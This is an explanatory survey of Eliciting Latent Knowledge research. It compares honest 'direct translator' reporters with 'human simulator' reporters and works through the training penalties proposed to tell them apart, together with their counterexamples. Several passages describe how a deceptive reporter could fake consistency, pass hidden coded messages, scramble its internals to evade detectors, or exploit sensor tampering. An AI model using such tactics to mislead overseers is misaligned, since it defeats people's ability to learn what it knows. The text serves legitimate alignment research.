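Christiano soon concluded that his scheme didn't appear to work when the difficulty is translating between two world models. The honest model then has to specify $c$. The simulator has to specify the human world model instead, but it can use the fact that the predictor's model describes the same world. People may have acquired their world model largely by looking for simple explanations that predict well, so its description could be fairly short, but there is no similar reason to expect $c$ to be short.

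### Large objects in the Game of Life

We can compare the lengths of the two descriptions in the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks cells and people think in terms of objects. The human simulator needs the human model, which includes rules such as "active regions settle into stable ones on 10% of steps" and "active regions emit a diagonal mover on 2% of steps." The direct translator needs a dictionary that matches objects to patterns of cells.

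Christiano and colleagues compare the dictionary with the human model, since the other parts of both reporters are short. If an object is made of more cells, its entry in the dictionary gets longer in proportion, because the entry has to specify every cell. The rules for how the object behaves hardly change. In the simplest encoding, which uses one bit per cell, the figures are:

| Square that contains the object | Bits to list its cells | Bits to state how many are live |
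|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 cells | 9 | 4 |
| 100 by 100 cells | 10,000 | 14 |
| 1,000 by 1,000 cells | 1,000,000 | 20 |

With large enough objects, the dictionary is longer than the whole human model. It may even be longer than the predictor's rules, which fit in a few lines, although the predictor must also specify how likely each starting position is. Larger objects also slow translation, because the translator must check every cell of a pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who live among larger objects also make coarser observations, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's.

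The table gives the longest possible entries. A very repetitive pattern would have a much shorter description, so the reversal requires objects that are large and irregular.

An earlier analysis, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, gives a different reason to expect the simulator. In its example, people divide the grid into "still life," which doesn't change, "soup," which changes unpredictably, and gliders, which move. The model needs an accurate world model to make predictions and the human world model to understand the questions. Once it has both, connecting them through the observations takes only a few more bits, fewer than describing the direct correspondence between them. The resulting reporter would mistake soup that kept its cell count constant for still life.

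If that is right, the translator loses its main advantage, because it has to contain the human model too. This seems most likely when a reporter answers many kinds of question and has to know how people expect objects to behave to understand the questions. A reporter asked only whether a glider is in a certain place could answer using just the glider's pattern.

### Whether the correspondence has to be long

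A dictionary entry can describe a pattern instead of listing its cells. "The five-cell pattern that moves diagonally" identifies the glider, and a search can find the cells. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar way to shorten the translator for a predictor that reasons about quarks. The reporter would specify only that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. A search would then look for a function that fits these facts. This could be shorter than the simulator, because a few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, whereas the simulator needs everything people believe about them.

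But "whatever would make a person think there is a diamond" may fit the same facts, so the search could return a simulator. To prevent this, the reporter would have to limit the search to a family of functions that excludes simulators. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether such a family exists.

Christiano had doubts about the claim that the correspondence must be long, and called the whole argument "kind of shaky." The predictor's world model and $c$ together imply most of what people expect to happen, so $c$ might shorten the description of the human model by at least the length of $c$. He thought it less likely, but possible, that requiring the two world models to be consistent would leave only a few possible correspondences. He also suggested that $c$ could be written at least partly in a form people can read, since it leads to states they understand. People could then judge which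 correspondences were plausible, and the choice would depend less on which one a neural network can represent in the fewest bits.

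## Which reporter is faster to run

A function that takes few bits to describe can still take a long time to run. A preference for fast reporters might therefore favor the direct translator even when a preference for simple ones favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider capping the amount of computation a reporter may use, or adding a penalty for it, so that training minimizes

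$$\text{loss on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{average time per answer},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much time counts. If both reporters fit every label, training should prefer the faster one.

According to the argument from economy, the direct translator is faster to run because it only has to look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to do inference in a whole human model. If the question is about a single fact, the translator has even less to look up, but the simulator still has to do nearly all of its inference.

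### A fixed cost and a growing one

The first reply resembles the one about simplicity. The simulator's work depends on the human model, which stays the same size, while the translator's work may grow with the predictor. In a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, so its total work could be large even if it does little with each one.

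Some invented figures show where the order changes. Suppose the simulator needs $10^9$ operations to answer a question, whatever the predictor is like. The translator reads one variable in every thousand and spends ten operations on each. For a predictor with $N$ variables,

$$T_{\text{simulator}} = 10^9, \qquad T_{\text{translator}} = 10 \times \frac{N}{1{,}000} = \frac{N}{100}.$$

The two are equal when $N$ is $10^{11}$.

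| Variables in the predictor | Translator's operations | Simulator's operations | Faster reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^9$ | $10^7$ | $10^9$ | Translator, by a factor of 100 |
| $10^{11}$ | $10^9$ | $10^9$ | Neither |
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^9$ | Simulator, by a factor of 100 |

If the translator had to read only one variable in a million, the crossing would move up to $10^{14}$ variables. It would disappear only if the amount the translator has to read stopped growing with the size of the predictor, for instance because predictors of every size kept the diamond's location in one easily found place.

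### When the simulator has to work harder

A fixed amount of computation is realistic for a simulator that copies a person's ordinary reasoning. But if an operator who knows what she did labels the training scenes, that simulator gets some of them wrong. The remaining alternative to the translator is a simulator that does the best inference it can in the human model, and the computation it needs depends on how hard the scenes are. The predictor also had to solve these inference problems to forecast the video. The translator can reuse its solutions, while the simulator has to solve the problems from scratch.

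If matching the predictor's conclusions takes the simulator ten operations for every variable in the predictor, the simulator needs $10N$ operations while the translator still needs $N/100$. The translator is then a thousand times faster for a predictor of any size.

Reuse helps the translator less with description length than with running time. It can shorten the description by at most the length of the human model, which has an upper limit. It can also save the time a simulator would spend on inference in that model, which can keep growing as computers get faster and problems get harder.

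Christiano and colleagues reply that the problems in the training set may not be hard enough. If a reporter could do exact inference in the human model, the compute it needs would be constant again, and translation would be slower than this inference for a large enough predictor. But exact inference isn't possible in general, and they give an encrypted message as an extreme example of where it fails.

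Suppose a visitor holds an encrypted note up to the vault's camera, and the builders ask the reporter what it says. The person who wrote the note can supply the correct label. If the only way to read it is to try every 128-bit key, there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ keys, far too many for either the simulator or the predictor to try. Since the predictor hasn't decrypted the note, the translator has no decrypted text to report. Both reporters get the question wrong, so training on this question doesn't favor either one.

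A problem favors the translator only if the predictor solves it while forecasting, solving it again from the human model would take a lot of computation, and people know the answer. Such problems may be hard to find because the simulator starts with the finished forecast, so the answer has to affect the video without being easy to work out from it. If the visitor later holds up the decrypted text, for example, the simulator can read it.

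### Why speed alone isn't enough

Hubinger is more skeptical of this approach in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He argues that a strong enough preference for speed would select a table of memorized answers instead of the translator or the simulator, since looking up an answer is faster than working one out. The table would answer every training question correctly but would be useless for a new plan.

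Hubinger's other example is a program that predicts how balls bounce in a box. If the balls in the training data collide only with their near neighbors, the fastest program checks only nearby pairs. That program fails once the balls start to mix. A preference for simplicity does better here, because a rule that covers all pairs is shorter than one restricted to nearby pairs. Hubinger acknowledges that more varied training data might fix the problem.

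A commenter objected that a lookup table isn't always the fastest option. If time means the longest chain of logic gates in a circuit, finding one entry among a million takes about 20 steps, because each step can halve the number of candidates, while copying one bit of the input takes a single step. Hubinger answered that any realistic task would take longer than a table lookup, and reporting on a vault presumably would.

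To get rid of the table, the builders have to penalize description length as well as time, and this brings back the old difficulty. Let $K$ be a reporter's description length and $T$ its running time, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The translator has the lower total penalty if

$$\beta\,(T_{\text{simulator}} - T_{\text{translator}}) > \alpha\,(K_{\text{translator}} - K_{\text{simulator}}).$$

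In the earlier example with a predictor that tracks fields, the translator took 110,000 bits and the simulator 100,000, so training would favor the translator only if the time it saved were worth more than 10,000 bits. If larger predictors need ever longer translators, a fixed speed advantage would eventually be too small, and a growing one might not grow fast enough. For this reason, Hubinger groups speed with several other additions to a simplicity penalty that help the translator but don't solve the worst case.

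The builders would also have to choose the weights, and they couldn't tell from the labeled scenes whether they had chosen well. Counting the logic gates in a circuit avoids this choice, because the count reflects both the length of the circuit's description and how much work it does. Hubinger had no strong reason to think that gate counting would balance the two correctly, or that it wouldn't. He expected that favoring speed more would probably make AI systems safer, though it might make them perform worse.

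### Penalizing late parts of the computation

A penalty can also include the predictor's computation. The predictor computes its variables in some order, and the forecast video comes last, or furthest *downstream*. A translator shouldn't need the video, because it reads the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is much like attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring the ones attached to earlier layers.

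The penalty on the reporter's own computation has to stay. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all of the predictor's computation itself.

Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events minute by minute. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera at minute 5 and takes the diamond at minute 10. At minute 50 the screen rips, and people watching the video see the empty pedestal. They correctly answer that the diamond is gone, so both reporters have to give this answer. The translator can give it once the predictor reaches minute 10. The simulator can't give it until the predictor reaches minute 50, because its answer depends on whether people find out about the theft. It therefore needs five times as much of the predictor's computation.

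An experiment on language models gives some support to reading from earlier layers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob." In one task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They then trained *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to predict Alice's answers, and tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name.

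Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, even when the model's output was false. Probes on later layers were less predictable, and the earliest layers carried little information of any kind. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer whose probe has at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing, measured on data like the training set. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88.

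A later result shows how such a rule can go wrong. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. When similar statements contained "not," the probes in layers 4 to 10 rated the false ones as true and the true ones as false, but probes in the middle layers did not make this error. If the builders had only statements without "not," they would see nothing wrong with layer 4, and a preference for early layers would lead them to choose it. Both experiments are only loosely analogous to the proposal, because the layers of a language model don't correspond to successive minutes in a vault.

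### When belief is settled before the truth

The ripped screen example favors the translator because the theft is certain before anyone could know whether people will find out. Christiano and colleagues found a case where the order is reversed.

If running the predictor takes a great deal of compute, a reporter can avoid much of it by stopping as soon as it has a good argument for its answer. Even a long search for such an argument can reduce the total compute. If $10^{13}$ operations remain, a search with a 1% chance of making them unnecessary saves compute on average as long as it takes fewer than $10^{11}$ operations.

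An honest reporter answers "yes" once it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe. A faster reporter answers "yes" once it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. The second reporter is never slower than the first, and its shortcut causes no errors in training, where people's beliefs are correct.

Training will favor the second reporter if the shortcut saves time on even some of the labeled scenes. Suppose the camera in one scene freezes at minute 2 on a picture of the diamond, and nobody comes near the vault for the rest of the hour. The honest reporter has to keep checking for a later theft. The second reporter stops at minute 2 and gives the same correct answer.

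Now the vault faces a very competent robber:

1. At minute 2 he tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he leaves no clue that a person could notice.
2. He will take the diamond only if he can do it undetected. The predictor hasn't yet worked out whether he will go ahead.
3. It is already clear that people won't believe the diamond is gone, so the fast reporter says "yes" and stops.
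4. At minute 10 he takes the diamond. The honest reporter has waited for this and says "no."

The robber could equally be the vault's own AI system, whose search would tend to find the one kind of tampering the reporter misses.

The Alignment Research Center's contest produced several variations on the downstream penalty. Some entrants proposed penalizing the reporter for the number of activations it reads. Others proposed training another model to reconstruct the video from those activations and penalizing the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. Both ideas fail if the reporter can choose what to read as it goes along, because working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true, or takes activations that are less useful for reconstructing the video.

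The builders could instead decide in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, in the order it inferred them. The diamond's location could then be anywhere in the list, so an honest reporter limited to a fixed part of it couldn't reliably answer.

Another suggestion was to train many reporters, each on a different random selection of activations, in the hope that some would get enough to translate but too few to simulate. This fails if simulating takes far fewer activations than translating, because nearly every selection that is enough for translating could then be enough for simulating too.

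### Whether some dataset would favor translation

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the speed penalty offers "much more hope" than the strategies they had considered earlier. They couldn't rule out a dataset that gives the translator a large enough speed advantage for training to favor it. Its scenes would have to be as hard as possible for a simulator but easy for anyone who knew what had really happened. They had no method for making such scenes and would have asked highly skilled labelers to invent them. Checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across scenes might make simulation even harder.

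Hard scenes wouldn't be enough on their own. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator, and the rule that answers too early, for example, might save more.

The 2026 impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because a speed penalty favors whichever agent answers faster. They also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its world model, and they ignore differences in computing power. Under that assumption, no inference problem is too hard for the simulator, so hard inference can't give the translator the advantage it might otherwise have.

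A speed penalty may be useful even if the translator isn't the fastest reporter. The reporter that answers too early still relies on direct translation for some answers, and adds a shortcut. If the best reporter under a penalty always contained a translator, the builders could try to extract it. Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to search for information that helps people answer the training questions while keeping the penalty low. That information might include a translator and various shortcuts. People could drop the shortcuts and answer with the translator. This approach depends on improving the penalties until a typical bad reporter has to be able to translate. Christiano and colleagues thought that plausible but less than 50% likely.

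## Other differences a training penalty could use

Penalties on description length and running time depend on a reporter's size or how much computation it does. The builders could also penalize a reporter for how it uses the predictor, or for patterns in its answers across many scenes. Christiano and colleagues examined two such penalties in 2021, and entrants in a contest the next year proposed many more.

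### How many predictors a reporter works with

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To say whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. That works only if those variables represent what the translator takes them to represent, so most changes to the predictor would make the translator's answers nonsensical. A human simulator only needs to find the actions and the videos, and keeps giving sensible answers when the rest of the predictor changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing reporters that can be used with many different predictors and still give answers that look plausible to a person who sees the forecast.

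Let $K(R)$ be the reporter's description length and $N$ the number of predictors it works with. The penalty is

$$K(R) + \log_2 N.$$

A translator that works with few predictors already contains a lot of information about the real one, and $\log_2 N$ is the number of additional bits needed to identify it. The sum is therefore the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and the predictor together. Suppose the translator takes 110,000 bits and the simulator 100,000, as before, and the predictor takes 50,000, so there are $2^{50{,}000}$ possible predictors. All these figures are invented.

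| Reporter | Its own length | $\log_2 N$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 110,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Human simulator | 100,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Human simulator that checks the predictor | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

The checking simulator stores a description of the real predictor. Before answering, it makes a few spot checks, and it gives nonsense answers if the predictor doesn't match. It therefore works with only one predictor, but here the stored description uses more bits than it saves.

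If the predictor takes only 5,000 bits to describe, the checking simulator's total falls to 105,000, while the translator's is at least 110,000. The term $\log_2 N$ can never exceed the predictor's length, so the penalty can't make up for a gap between the two reporters that is larger than that length. An enormous predictor can still have a short description if it applies the same few rules over and over, as a simulation of atoms would. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is typical.

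Nobody can count the predictors directly, so the proposed estimate starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for a simpler one with which the reporter still gives plausible answers. The simpler the predictor it finds, the larger the penalty. The search might find a predictor that assigns zero probability to anything interesting happening, so the plausibility test has to cover conditional probabilities too, such as how likely the diamond is to vanish if a robber gets in. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the search too hard.

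### A telltale correlation

A human simulator treats each scene separately, so its answers about different scenes may be inconsistent. The builders could look for two scenes that have nearly identical actions and videos, but where tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that describes tampering in that scene and denies it in the other is probably a simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also work out a less obvious sign. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, $X$, such as repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory. $X$ can corrupt the camera, and the predictor accounts for this by giving tampering a probability of 49% when a plan has $X$. People can notice $X$ but don't know what it does, so they put the probability of tampering at 1%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the robber.

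Assume that tampering and stopping the robber are independent, and that tampering always makes the diamond look safe. The diamond then looks safe unless neither happens:

$$\begin{aligned}P_{\text{predictor}}(\text{looks safe} \mid X) &= 1 - 0.51 \times 0.99 = 0.4951,\\ P_{\text{people}}(\text{looks safe} \mid X) &= 1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.0199.\end{aligned}$$

A person who sees the diamond has two equally good explanations. Each has a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%, and the chance that both are true is 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.5%. The simulator reports these beliefs whenever the forecast shows the diamond, which is 49.51% of the time. Otherwise the theft is visible, and it reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. Over all plans with $X$, the two reporters give these figures:

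| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond are almost mutually exclusive, although they are unrelated in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's probability that both occur. That figure applies to plans with $X$ where the diamond looks safe. Over all plans with $X$, the probability is 0.25%, which makes the effect slightly stronger.

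Dividing the simulator's figure for both by the figure for independent events gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{people}}(\text{looks safe} \mid X)}{P_{\text{predictor}}(\text{looks safe} \mid X)} = \frac{0.0199}{0.4951} \approx 0.04.$$

The correlation therefore comes from people's mistaken expectations about the video. If they expected the diamond to look safe as often as the predictor predicts, the ratio would be 1 and the correlation would disappear. If they expected it more often than that, the simulator would report a positive correlation. The builders can compare people's expectations with the predictor's output to decide whether to penalize positive or negative correlation. In a real vault the events might not be independent, since the system may have the resources for only one of them, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator would still report a more negative correlation than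 the translator in cases like this one.

### A reporter that fakes consistency

A bad reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for facts that will show a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers until the correlation is gone, without changing what the video should show. It might even look more consistent than an honest reporter, because the human world model contains errors and true answers won't always fit it. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this strategy alone would defeat penalties on inconsistency.

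Most of this work depends only on the human model, whose size is fixed. But the reporter also has to determine which way people are wrong about $X$, and the obvious method is to run the whole predictor on several plans. A model of intermediate size might be enough. Suppose it is twice as large as the human model, the predictor is $10^{12}$ times as large as the human model, and computation per run is proportional to model size. A million runs of the intermediate model would then take 1/500,000 of the computation of one predictor run. This works only if such a model exists and catches the errors that the builders test for.

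The builders can make faking harder by drawing scenes at random, so that the reporter doesn't know which other answers it has to match. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result about computation, that a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. This is because each prover has to keep a false story consistent without knowing what the other was asked. Similarly, answering honestly might be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues still suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call their argument "very far from watertight."

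In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. A translator's answers might fit this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each fact and a strong connection between the two neurons. A simulator's answers fit it because the simulator looks for explanations of the video that people would accept. The builders could train a reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, and prefer short explanations. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet say what counts as a reason. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach with the same practical aim of separating forecasts in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to.

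### Answers that vary with hidden facts

The contest drew 197 proposals in January and February 2022. To win a prize, according to Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive every counterexample already described. Those counterexamples allow translation to cost more than simulation by any factor, both in bits and in computation. This makes many penalties easy to defeat. If some trick hides the simulator from a penalty, training will still prefer the simulator as long as

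$$C_{\text{simulator}} + C_{\text{trick}} < C_{\text{translator}}.$$

In the earlier example with $10^{13}$ variables, the simulator needed $10^9$ operations and the translator $10^{11}$. A trick could take 98 times as much computation as the simulator, and the two together would still be faster than translating. The outcome depends on whether such a trick exists and whether the computation it needs stays small as the predictor grows.

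One group of entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. A hidden theft changes the translator's answer but not the simulator's, so a penalty could favor answers that change with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict.

A simulator can satisfy this penalty by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness. In the memory example, a person who sees the diamond thinks tampering and a successful defense are equally likely. The reporter can choose between them based on whether an unrelated activation is high or low. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but contain no information about the diamond. This takes almost no extra work, and the Alignment Research Center had already listed the counterexample, so these proposals received only honorable mentions.

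One team objected that its penalty applied to the reporter's probabilities, not to single answers, so random changes would make the reporter less accurate and raise its training loss. This discourages random changes on labeled questions, but the reporter could still randomize where people would be unsure, because those questions have no labels.

Other entrants tried to detect the simulator by its internal model of human reasoning. They would train a second model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if those predictions were good. But a simulator's internal computation could be scrambled without changing its answers. Many researchers think it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it, and much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals. Ordinary training doesn't favor scrambled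 simulators, but this penalty would. Scrambling also defeats a stronger version of the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, in which reporters that would do so after a small change are penalized too.

### Answers that help with a task

Random answers are of little use for learning what the predictor knows. Many entrants therefore proposed giving the reporter's answers to a second AI with limited computing power, and rewarding the reporter if its answers helped the second AI guess the predictor's activations, forecast the video or protect the sensors.

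Krakovna, Varma and Kumar split the predictor into two parts. One infers what is happening, and the other has to forecast the video by querying the reporter. If the reporter simulates people, the forecasting part gets no information about anything people would miss. Its forecasts should then be worse on videos that take superhuman understanding to predict, so training should favor the translator.

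However, the two parts could develop a private code. If a reporter can say "yes" in eight different ways, its choice of wording can carry three bits, and a thousand answers can carry 3,000 bits. It can also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. An arbitrary yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, while a true answer carries only about 0.47 bits on average if the receiver already assigns "yes" a 90% probability. The code can therefore be more useful than honesty. The Alignment Research Center thinks such channels are essentially always available, and doesn't consider this a real further assumption.

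Krakovna and colleagues suggest penalizing answers that are long, unpredictable or unlike human language, but note that this could make the forecasts worse. Others would allow only a few fixed answers and require them to be consistent. The reporter would then have to encode its message in a complete, believable story. For example, it could use its answers about the far side of the moon, which has no bearing on the video. The builders can refuse to ask about the moon, but where tampering is plausible, the video doesn't settle many relevant facts, including whether there was any tampering, and the reporter could use those instead.

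Encoding a message this way may take too much computation. The organizers gave these proposals prizes and concede that their reply needs a substantive further assumption, that an efficient code exists. Krakovna and colleagues agree that simple penalties like theirs don't cover this case.

In a related proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons with the human world model. A translator would give that AI an accurate description of the scene, and the AI's conclusions could save the predictor some work. A simulator would gain nothing, because it has already done the same reasoning. But the predictor might save even more work by describing an imaginary scene in which a computer in the corner runs whatever calculation the predictor needs and everything depends on the result. The AI would then do the calculation, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to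 do with the vault.

Rewarding answers that help *people* predict the video would favor the simulator. Suppose a screen hides the theft. The translator tells the owner that the diamond is gone, so she wrongly expects to see an empty pedestal unless she also learns about the screen. The simulator tells her that the diamond is safe, so she correctly expects to see it.

### Small changes in the world

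A robber puts a screen in front of the camera while he steals the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up at his first attempt and half as long at each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the translator describes them in almost the same way. The simulator reports a theft the first nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe.

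This suggests penalizing the reporter when its answers change a lot but the world has changed only a little. The builders can't measure changes in the world directly, so they would compare scenes that produce similar activations in the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes few activations but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answer has to change sharply, and a simulator's answers could easily be smoother.

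Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might not help either, because the world itself doesn't always change smoothly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. The organizers awarded this proposal a prize but knew of no definition of smoothness that would reliably favor the translator. Their counterexample depends on how the predictor represents the world, so the penalty might still work if the predictor's activations change gradually as the scene does.

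### Discarding what the simulator needs

The builders could also compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. They would train a compressor to keep enough information to answer a large set of questions, but too little to reconstruct the video. An honest reporter could still answer, but a human simulator would no longer have the observations it starts from.

But the compressor could do the simulating, by working out what a person would believe after watching the video and storing only those beliefs in the shortest possible code. The reporter would then report those beliefs, including the mistaken ones. This code can be shorter than any that would support honest translation, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

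The trick may require too much computation. In its simplest form, the compressor has to go through one possible world for each combination of answers, and a hundred independent yes-or-no questions have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but the organizers call it a further pessimistic assumption that they are generally available. They also say that the proposal does seem to make things harder for a bad reporter.

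### Asking what would have happened

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski proposes testing whether the reporter's answers are connected to the predictor's reasoning. A person asks what would follow if the answer to one question were different, for example if a thief had taken the diamond. The system makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then recomputes everything that depends on the changed parts. The reporter answers further questions from the new state without being told the supposition. The person then judges whether those answers make sense.

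If the reporter is a translator, a person's supposing that the diamond was stolen should change what the predictor believes about the diamond, and the reporter's other answers should change to match. A simple simulator bases its answers only on the new forecast, so if the forecast still shows the diamond, it says that everything is fine despite the supposed theft.

Demski himself gives the counterexample. The reporter can use one part of the predictor's state as a notepad. If the notepad looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If the notepad has been changed, the reporter reads the change as a coded message, such as "suppose that the diamond is gone," and simulates a person who has been told that. Twenty bits are enough to identify one of a million suppositions, while moving the diamond in the predictor's world model might require changing thousands of activations.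 Because the system looks for the smallest change, it would write the message on the notepad instead of moving the diamond.

Demski points out that such a reporter looks suspicious because it always consults the same place. The builders could require each answer to depend on its own fixed part of the predictor, which would make it harder to pass notes. But an honest reporter can't meet that requirement if the predictor stores facts in an unpredictable order.

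### Using several penalties at once

Christiano and colleagues would still use some of these penalties if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as a problem if even one reporter reported tampering. When reporters that did well in training disagree about a new plan, the reassuring ones are probably telling people what they would have believed anyway. Because one report of tampering is enough, the builders can try a penalty without worrying that it might favor the simulator.

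Some contest entrants suggested keeping only the reporters that agreed with most of the others. That would discard an honest reporter whenever simulators were in the majority. Listening to the minority instead stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or differing from the rest.

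## Reporters that translate in part and simulate in part

A reporter can translate for some questions and simulate for others. The reporter that answers too early, for example, translates on most scenes but goes by people's beliefs once those are settled. The Alignment Research Center thinks some kinds of training are likely to produce a mixture like this. If so, the owner needs to know when her reporter is translating.

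### Where a reporter can switch

Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that describes a room as constantly changing physical fields, while people think of it as containing solid objects. At 7:05 someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one. A reporter might translate the fields into positions and correctly say that a chair is by the table. But when asked whether it is the *same* chair as before, the reporter might answer as a person watching the video would, and wrongly say yes. Its method depends on the variable, since it translates to report an object's position but simulates a person to report the object's identity.

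A reporter can also answer the same question by translating in some scenes and simulating in others. If people mislabeled the poorly lit training scenes, the reporter might look up the diamond's location in good light and predict people's opinions in bad light.

Whether a reporter translates or simulates can also depend on how the predictor stores a fact. In the Game of Life, a predictor could track whole gliders in quiet regions and single cells in busy ones. A reporter that can translate only the predictor's record of gliders would answer "Is there a glider here?" honestly in a quiet region. In a busy region, it would work out what a person would infer from the cell counts.

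A mixed reporter contains a simulator and part of a translator, so its description is longer than the simulator's alone. If the simulator takes 100,000 bits and the partial translator 20,000, the mixture takes about 120,000. A simplicity penalty on the finished reporter would favor dropping the translator. Training would keep the mixture only if translating saves time, fits labels that simulation gets wrong, or was learned earlier in training.

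### A sequence of small updates

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes in the 2022 contest for proposals that rely on what a reporter has already learned. The builders train a series of gradually stronger predictors, $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_N$, with a reporter for each, $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_N$. They don't ask for the last reporter to be simple. They ask for each *change* to be simple, and so penalize

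$$K(R_{k+1} \mid R_k),$$

the number of bits needed to describe the new reporter to someone who already has the old one.

For a simple enough predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer, so $R_1$ has a good chance of being honest. Suppose this first translator takes 20,000 bits, and each stronger predictor requires another 2,000 bits of corrections. By $M_{51}$ the translator has grown to 120,000 bits, and an ordinary simplicity penalty would favor a simulator of 100,000. Under the new penalty, each step adds only 2,000 bits for correcting the translator, compared with roughly 100,000 for bringing in a simulator, so the translator always has the lower penalty. These figures, like those below, are invented.

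This is a more precise version of the common hope that a system that learns honesty early will stay honest. It depends on the predictors changing gradually in the ways that matter for translation.

### When the predictor gains a second way of predicting

The Alignment Research Center replies that there may be fundamentally different ways to predict the same world, with nothing obvious in between. It calls them *modes*. Suppose $M_{51}$ forecasts entirely with gliders and other objects, and $M_{52}$ also starts to track cells. It averages the two forecasts:

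$$\text{forecast} = (1-w)\,F_{\text{objects}} + w\,F_{\text{cells}}.$$

The weight $w$ can rise smoothly from zero, so the predictor changes gradually, but the honest reporter can't change gradually because it needs a whole new translator for the cells even when $w$ is only 0.01. While $w$ is small, the reporter can ignore the new mode and make few mistakes. As $w$ grows, ignoring the mode causes too many mistakes, and the reporter has to add something.

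In this example, a translator for the cells takes 150,000 bits and a simulator takes 100,000. A reporter that treats the modes differently needs another 100 bits for a rule to choose between them. Because translating from objects is fast, the example also includes a small time penalty, converted into bits.

| What the reporter does | Bits added | Time penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates from both modes | 150,100 | 100 | 150,200 |
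| Translates from objects, simulates people for cells | 100,100 | 500 | 100,600 |
| Simulates people for both | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |

The mixed reporter beats the honest one by a wide margin because a simulator is much shorter than a second translator. It has a small lead over the pure simulator because it runs faster. Without the time penalty, the pure simulator would win by 100 bits, although gradient descent might still keep the old translator because it already works.

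A predictor might have its own way of converting between modes, such as turning a glider into cells when it needs to model an important region in detail. The reporter could reuse that conversion. But the counterexample concerns worlds where translation is more complex than either mode. There, the predictor may improve its forecasts more by using the same bits for the new mode than for conversion, until the new mode replaces the old one. The mixed reporter would then have nothing left to translate and would have become a human simulator.

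One commenter suggested training maps between neighboring predictors instead. Each map would recover the activations of $M_{k-1}$ from those of $M_k$, and only $M_1$ would need a reporter trained on human answers. A map could still simulate the weaker predictor instead of translating, but that predictor is nearly as complicated as the stronger one, so simulating it would save little. The commenter noted that this advantage could disappear if one predictor in the series were far more advanced than the one before it.

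### Mixtures in a compressor and in a cheating reporter

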